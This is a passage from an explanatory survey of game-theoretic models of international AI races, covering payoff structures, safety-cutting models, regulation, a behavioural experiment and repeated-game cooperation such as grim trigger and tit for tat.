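If its rival holds back, a country gains T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. The first term, the value of speed, is the increase in the chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first rather than second. If the value of speed is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and their payoffs have the order of a stag hunt.

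Suppose coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.25 (x), from 50 to 75 per cent. The value of speed is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2.

| Cost of acceleration | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

When c is 3, premise 2 is false, because a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and only 5 by accelerating. The countries may still race, because holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will hold back is above the value of speed divided by c, which here is two thirds. If c were 4, the threshold would be a half, and if c were 20, it would be a tenth. A greater shared danger therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires, but in this model never to zero.

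This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to bring the whole cost, c, on both. P therefore exceeds S by exactly the value of speed, and c drops out of the comparison. A country that holds back alone prevents none of the danger, and it bears the full cost even if it comes first with its own safer system. So holding back alone is worse than accelerating too, however large c is.

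Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. With the same numbers, if each country that accelerates adds a cost of 3, the payoffs become R = 6, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0. The game is then harmony, in which each country does better by holding back whatever the other does, so no trust is necessary. If the first country to accelerate adds only 1 but the second adds another 3, perhaps because a close race makes war likely, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2. This game is chicken, and each country will try to convince the other that it can't stop.

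Deadlock arises in this model only if c is negative, meaning that acceleration benefits everyone. Abraham and colleagues consider this implausible, but a government that believes the risks are small and wants the medicines and economic growth from AGI as soon as possible would disagree.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

A country that holds back might prevent a catastrophe if it wins with a safer system, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this into their model. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. Four variables determine the rest:

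- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leading state is ahead, starting from 0 when they are level.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. The loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** what both states lose in a catastrophe, compared with the value of 1 for a safe win. It can be far above 1.
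- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** doubt about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. In the equations it determines how much luck matters in deciding the winner.

Catastrophe is possible only if the winner has raced, in which case its probability is 15 per cent, but racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level.

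When two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The payoffs then depend on C as follows.

| Cost of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| C = 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust |
| C = 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

In *preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. For evenly matched states this is a prisoner's dilemma, and it lasts until C reaches about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in *trust*, a stag hunt. Above 8.9 they are in *harmony*, and each pauses even if the other races. A state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, because it may still win, but it also lowers its own chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 per cent. Pausing alone is therefore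 worthwhile only if catastrophe is very much worse than defeat.

In the fourth case, *subversion*, one state is clearly ahead and pauses, and the other exploits this by racing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2), and C is 2. If the leader pauses, the laggard accepts the risk of racing because it raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader's best reply is still to pause, because it would win 62 per cent of the time anyway and racing would endanger a probable victory. Assuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not help, because it would race even if it were certain of this. It would pause only if it faced a penalty for racing or received a share of the winner's benefits.

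Sharing the benefits helps in level races too. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, trust begins at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6, and harmony at 5.9 instead of 8.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because a sprint is worth less when luck plays a larger part. At σ = 0.2, the two boundaries are 0.8 and 2.2.

The figure of 15 per cent is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale, and an earlier one that gave a combined 31 per cent to bad or extremely bad outcomes. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. None of these surveys measured how much more dangerous it is to race than to pause, which is what the model needs. If the risk of racing were 5 per cent, trust between level states would begin at a cost of 2.9 and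 harmony at 5.2. (Harmony comes sooner because a smaller sacrifice of safety also buys less speed in this model.)

The word "pause" is a bigger difficulty. Roussel and colleagues want to show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but in their equations one of the two states still gets a superintelligence when both pause, and gets it without risk. Under a real moratorium, nobody would get one. If a state valued a world without superintelligence at 0.3 instead of the 0.5 that R is worth here, with everything else unchanged, preemption would last until C reached about 3.2. A state content with the world as it is might put that value above 0.5 and find restraint easier.

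### The argument that racing defeats itself

Other writers conclude that the race is a stag hunt by arguing about the payoffs directly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the two main assumptions made by advocates of an American race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both are true, a racing state has to get past three dangers before it gains anything.

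One risk of a race is war. A technology that could defeat any army and cancel any nuclear deterrent threatens the survival of everyone who doesn't have it, so a rival has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something that uses so much electricity and so many chips, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or the rival might think it can win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't help, because a rival that spies successfully keeps up, and one that fails has more reason to attack.

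The next danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its owner. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast leap in ability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, and a fast leap leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system. The last danger is the concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals.

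Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

But the threat of war could also lead to a different game. They assume that nothing is worse for a state than being at a rival's mercy, which makes S the worst payoff. If a government would rather be weaker than fight a nuclear war with its rival, and a mutual race probably ends in such a war, then P is worse than S. The game is then harmony if the government also prefers mutual restraint to winning, and chicken if it doesn't.

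*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revises it step by step. It uses payoff numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Step | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner gains less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
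| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For the first revision, they list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on giving AI the right goals directly addresses only the first. For the second revision, they argue that domination may require a very large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. The third revision reflects the lower risks under cooperation, including the risk of war, and what deterrence might add.

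Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second revision. This is true only of strict dominance. With T and R equal, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The stag hunt therefore depends on the last step, in which R rises from 3 to 5. They count the dangers of racing only against P, but a country that races alone may also lose control of its system. If they had subtracted 1 from T for this reason too, T would have been 2 after the second revision, already below R, and they would have reached the stag hunt sooner.

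Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that a race was under way when they wrote in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, an American decision to race could create the rival it was meant to defeat, as in the security dilemma. However, the agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote the later paper with Rendall, and Dung also co-wrote Roussel's.

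None of this settles what a government should do about a rival that will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic, but advocates of racing think it is the current situation.

### What leaders believe and what they want

The main reply to the argument that racing defeats itself is that leaders act on the risks they perceive, and may want victory more than the argument assumes. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, building is the safer choice.

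This is still a stag hunt, because if America were certain that China would hold back, it would rather hold back too than take the 10 per cent risk. But America would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint, whereas with the payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 it had to be only 11 per cent sure. Because it requires so much trust, this game is not much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

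The answer changes if loss of control is worse than domination. Suppose Chinese domination counts as a loss of 100 and loss of control as a loss of 300, and a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Holding back then has the lower expected loss, at 24 compared with 30 for building. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme form of this view when he considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. But a government whose first concern is its own survival may see no difference between domination and loss of control.

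Leaders may also weigh the third danger differently from their citizens. If a superintelligence would give unchecked power to the few people who control it, the public has a reason to oppose the race, but an ambitious leader who expects to be one of those people has a reason to win it. Two leaders may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even when their nations face a stag hunt.

American leaders have often talked more in public about winning the AI race than about its dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the risk are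 rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government fears the technology more than it fears losing the race.

In the RAND model, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the value of speed is 2, so a government that puts the cost of acceleration at 3 is in a stag hunt. If it comes to believe that first place is worth 20 instead of 10, the value of speed rises to 4.5 and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

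The two governments may also disagree about the risks and benefits, although Abraham and colleagues assume that they don't. Suppose one puts the cost at 1 and the other at 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would hold back if it could expect the first to do the same. Since it can't, it gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back, so it accelerates too. Inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the first government was racing.

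## How competition lowers safety in a race

A state or firm that goes ahead with a dangerous technology still has to decide how careful to be. A laboratory can test a new system for another year, for another week or not at all. In several models, competitors can give up safety bit by bit to gain speed, and researchers use these models to study how much they will give up.

### Racing to the precipice

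*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known of these models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, c. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
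3. A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity (e) is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The maximum capability (µ) determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which will rarely change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often will if they range from 0 to 1.

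Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

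s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team then wins half the time, and half of its wins end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would expect 0.5. Giving up safety doesn't improve either team's chance of winning, because both give up the same amount and the more capable team still wins. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but here each chooses how much safety to give up, not just whether to cooperate.

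The model assumes that every team knows how to be safe, since any team can have total safety if it accepts a lower score. In the formula *k* × *a*, this sets *k*, the chance that someone has found a safety measure that works, to 1. We can therefore use the model to explain how competition could cause a disaster that everyone knew how to avoid, but not to judge whether competition is a bigger obstacle than ignorance. The teams also choose only once, unlike the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which can slow down together as the race goes on.

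### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
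| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals would probably lose if it were careful, so it risks less by being careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. But under private information, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

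The more hostile rivals are to each other, the more they value winning relative to avoiding disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case in which governments see coming second as an infinite loss, and concludes that they would rationally dismantle their safeguards.

More surprisingly, teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, although we might expect them to make better decisions when they know more. A team that doesn't know its own capability might be in the lead, so cutting safety could endanger a victory it was going to have anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety.

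Knowing the rival's capability is dangerous when two teams are close. To overtake the leader, the second team has to go below the leader's safety level by the gap between their capabilities, Δ. The leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, because at that level overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the second team. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If both know this, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95, so the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. For two weak teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, knowing each other's capability lowers the risk from 70 to 50 per cent.

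Close races between strong teams outweigh the other cases in every row of the table, though only barely with five teams at full enmity. They do not outweigh the other cases when µ and e are both low. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent under private information and 42 per cent under public information.

### When luck also matters

The danger of a close race depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a rule that lets the state with the lower score sometimes win by luck. The new rule uses the formula from the model of Roussel and colleagues, applied to the gap between the two states' scores, with m, the "decisiveness" of the race, in place of 1/σ. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent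 when m is 10, and near certainty when m is 100.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because speed matters more in them. Decisiveness also determines whether public information, which lets states know each other's capabilities, does harm. In one set of simulations for two states with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, public information was safer. Having no information was never more dangerous than private information.

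Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They spent far more on it, kept it secret, and went on to test the bomb even though some physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

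Their example of dangerous secrecy is less convincing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that reliable information might have prevented this race. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, mostly after learning it was ahead. The example also concerns how many weapons a state built rather than how much safety it gave up, which is the subject of the model.

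They also change the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If a rival's failed test can cause a disaster too, safety becomes partly a public good, and each state has a reason to leave it to the other. With no information and an enmity of 1, states that were already cutting corners choose half as much safety if both sides' precautions count equally as they do if only the winner's count.

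### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

People may need to study a new technology for longer before anyone knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that become safer by waiting. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy the technology without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

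In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Deploying a weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose first that the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk. Both states are then willing to wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Given the example's other numbers, the race has about a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

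Now suppose engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent. That version becomes worth using, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if the risk fell to 5 per cent, the lowest the example allows, the chance of disaster would be slightly higher than at the start.

This is risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. It means that *k* and *a* may not be independent, as the formula *k* × *a* assumed, because a partly effective safety measure can make states less willing to hold back. The effect is smaller between bitter enemies. They are more likely to deploy the most powerful version anyway, and making it safer then simply lowers the risk. (The numbers are illustrative, and where several equilibria are possible, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one.)

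Their real-world example is fully autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major powers were not fielding these weapons because they feared terrible mistakes, and that modest safety improvements might persuade governments to field them while serious risks remained. They suggest that safety researchers might sometimes wait to share results until the results reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

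In this model, by contrast, helping a laggard catch up could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind the laggard is and how much it fears losing. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a real chance of winning, it gambles on that technology before understanding it. Catching up lets it get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. A laggard with little chance of winning stays out until it has caught up, and then the risk rises. Lowering enmity is more reliable, since it never raises the risk in any of these three models.

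### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that requiring precautions by law helps only under certain conditions when competition makes everyone less safe. In its evolutionary model, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most instead of calculating an equilibrium. They race in pairs through a number of rounds. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

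When the prize is large and close, it matters far more than the income from each round. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and the prize is worth 1 per round of safe development. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize in fewer rounds and gets 1.5 × (1 − p), while two unsafe developers get half of that each. As p varies, the payoffs form three of the two-by-two games described earlier.

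| Risk of setback (p) | T | R | P | S | Game | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe development, which pays them better |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development, though safety would pay better |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe development, though safety would pay better |
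| 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe development |

When p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is now the relative speed of unsafe development, developers do better if all of them are safe than if none are. At a speed of 1.5, that threshold is 33 per cent. But developers settle on safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent at the same speed. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. A law requiring safety makes developers better off only in this range. Below it, the law would make them worse off, and above it, they would be safe anyway. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone extends upwards until nobody can be relied on to be safe voluntarily, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

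If the prize is very far off, income from each round matters more, and developers mostly choose safety because they could lose customers if caught being careless. Han and colleagues find that when the risk of a setback is also low, developers may be too cautious and closer monitoring can reduce welfare.

However, they define welfare as the average payoff of the developers, while the claim about dangerous technology concerns harm to everyone else. In the first row of the table, two unsafe developers together earn 0.2 more than two safe ones. A law requiring safety would still be worthwhile if the unsafe developers caused more than 0.2 of expected harm to outsiders. A developer that suffers a setback in this model also loses no more than it has earned, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues a catastrophe can cause a loss ten times the value of winning. The thresholds of 33 and 78 per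 cent therefore do not apply to technologies that could kill large numbers of people.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end received a prize of 100, which tied players shared.

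Only winners risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. Each Unsafe choice increased that risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half of that.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first result counts against the evolutionary model, in which developers with the same speed advantage are unsafe at 60 per cent and safe at 90.

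One possible explanation is that a single unsafe choice carried little risk in every group. Two players who always chose Safe earned 59 each on average. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the most dangerous group, giving expected earnings of about 99. That tempts players to get slightly ahead and gives their rivals a reason to respond.

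When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If two players were level and one had chosen Safe in the previous round, that player's odds of now choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

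The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of being behind was to make that player less likely to choose Unsafe again.

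These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the registered predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. They are also correlations, and don't show that an opponent's previous choice caused a player's choice, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and generals or executives might behave differently. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out the harm that a technology race can do to others. People might take more care if a mistake would hurt strangers, or less if most of the harm would fall on someone else. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behavior was due to competition and how much to the higher pay for choosing Unsafe. That would require a comparison group that developed the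 technology alone.

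## Restraint sustained by the threat of retaliation

Premise 3 is that nobody can compel the actors to hold back. This is true of great powers. But in most of the models so far, rivals choose only once, while real rivals deal with each other for years. Each can therefore hold back while threatening to race if the other does. The theory of repeated games describes when such a threat is enough to sustain restraint.

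### The grim trigger

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and neither knows when the game will end. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next year is worth now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The factor is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. If a government would value a certain payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff today, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the game will be over by then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

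Each state follows *grim trigger*, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and defecting for ever after. If neither defects, each gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total today. A state that defects gets T in the first year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 for the threat to sustain cooperation. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the threat does not deter defection. The threat is believable because a state that expects its rival to defect forever does best by defecting too. Defection is the dominant strategy in a single round but not in the repeated game, because a state's choice now affects what its rival does later.

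This assumes that each state learns of a defection before the next round. Suppose it goes unseen for L periods, counting the one in which it begins. The defector gets T in all of those periods and P only afterwards, so the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At a discount factor of 0.9, δ^L is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven. Cooperation therefore survives a delay of six periods but not seven.

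| Discount factor | Longest delay that cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

The larger the gain from defecting, the shorter the delay in discovering a breach that cooperation can survive. If T were 9 instead of 5, the discount factor to the power L would have to be at least 0.75, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per period, cooperation would survive a delay of only two periods. Reviewing the agreement every month instead of every year doesn't help if discovering a breach still takes as many years.

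### What the folk theorem leaves open

Grim trigger is one example of a much more general result. Game theorists knew the result for years before anyone published a full proof, so they call it the *folk theorem*. It covers any average payoffs that the players can jointly reach and that give each player more than the others can hold him down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs. (The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong version in 1986.)

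In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. The theorem therefore allows an average of 3 each, but also 4 for one player and 1.5 for the other, if one defects every second round and the other always cooperates. It is also an equilibrium for both to defect forever. The theorem shows that rivals can cooperate without an enforcer, but it doesn't predict whether they will or how they will divide the gains.

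The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be last. If they do know, both defect in that round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

Mistakes are a more practical problem. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has defected, two states using grim trigger have only a 36 per cent chance of still cooperating after 50 years.

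The players may also renegotiate. Under grim trigger, both get 1 a year after a defection when they could have 3, so they have good reason to forgive and start again. But a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from defecting. One solution is penance, in which the defector cooperates for a year while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 that year, so it has no reason to waive the penance. Compared with cooperating throughout, the defector gains 2 and then loses 3, which is enough to deter it if its discount factor is at least two thirds. Penance is easier to imagine in a tariff dispute than in an arms race, where the defector would have to stop arming while its rival overtook it.

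### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem doesn't establish which strategy does well against unknown opponents. Robert Axelrod studied this around 1980 by inviting experts to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The winner was the simplest program, *tit for tat*, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many designed to improve on the winner, and tit for tat won again.

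Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total points by getting many opponents to cooperate. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving at once and being easy to understand. The eight best entries in the first tournament all followed the rule of never defecting first.

Axelrod also described cooperation between enemies in the trenches of the First World War, where nobody could compel it. Units that faced each other for weeks often settled into a system of "live and let live". They shelled at predictable hours or aimed to miss, and answered a real attack with two or three of their own. Commanders eventually broke the system by ordering raids, whose results they could check by counting prisoners and casualties. The system had depended on small units that stayed in one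 place and could see whether the other side was keeping to it.

Tit for tat's victories depended partly on the other entries. Axelrod pointed out that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalysed the first tournament in 2015 and found that tit for tat's success also depended on the tournament's design, how the winner was chosen and the exact payoffs.

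Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. If accidents keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average is 2.25, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a version that forgives some defections does better. With these payoffs, it should forgive about one in three.

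That is reasonable advice when a single defection costs little. It is harder to follow if one unanswered defection could decide the whole contest.

### A technology that ends the game

Rivals racing for a decisive technology may have no later rounds in which to retaliate. RAND's repeated model, by Abraham and colleagues, includes this possibility. In each round, there is a probability p that neither country develops AGI, in which case both collect an interim return on their investment and choose again. With probability 1 − p, one of them develops AGI, the payoffs of the one-round model apply, and the game ends.

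Take the version of that model that was a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 7, R = 6 and P = 5, and suppose for now that the interim returns are the same at either pace. The grim-trigger condition then becomes

p^L ≥ (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = 0.5,

where L is again the number of rounds before the rival notices. The probability that AGI has not yet arrived takes the place of the discount factor. Even a perfectly patient country will defect if AGI is likely to arrive before its rival can respond. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, restraint survives a delay of six rounds. At 20 per cent it survives three, and above 50 per cent it fails even if each country discovers a defection before the next round.

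The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as the technology gets closer. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed and leave a changing probability to future work. If instead both countries know that the chance will rise above 50 per cent in some future round and stay there, they will race from that round onward, whatever happened before. Restraint in the previous round then earns no reward, so they race in that round too, and cooperation unravels round by round back to the present, as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when the chance will pass 50 per cent helps to sustain cooperation.

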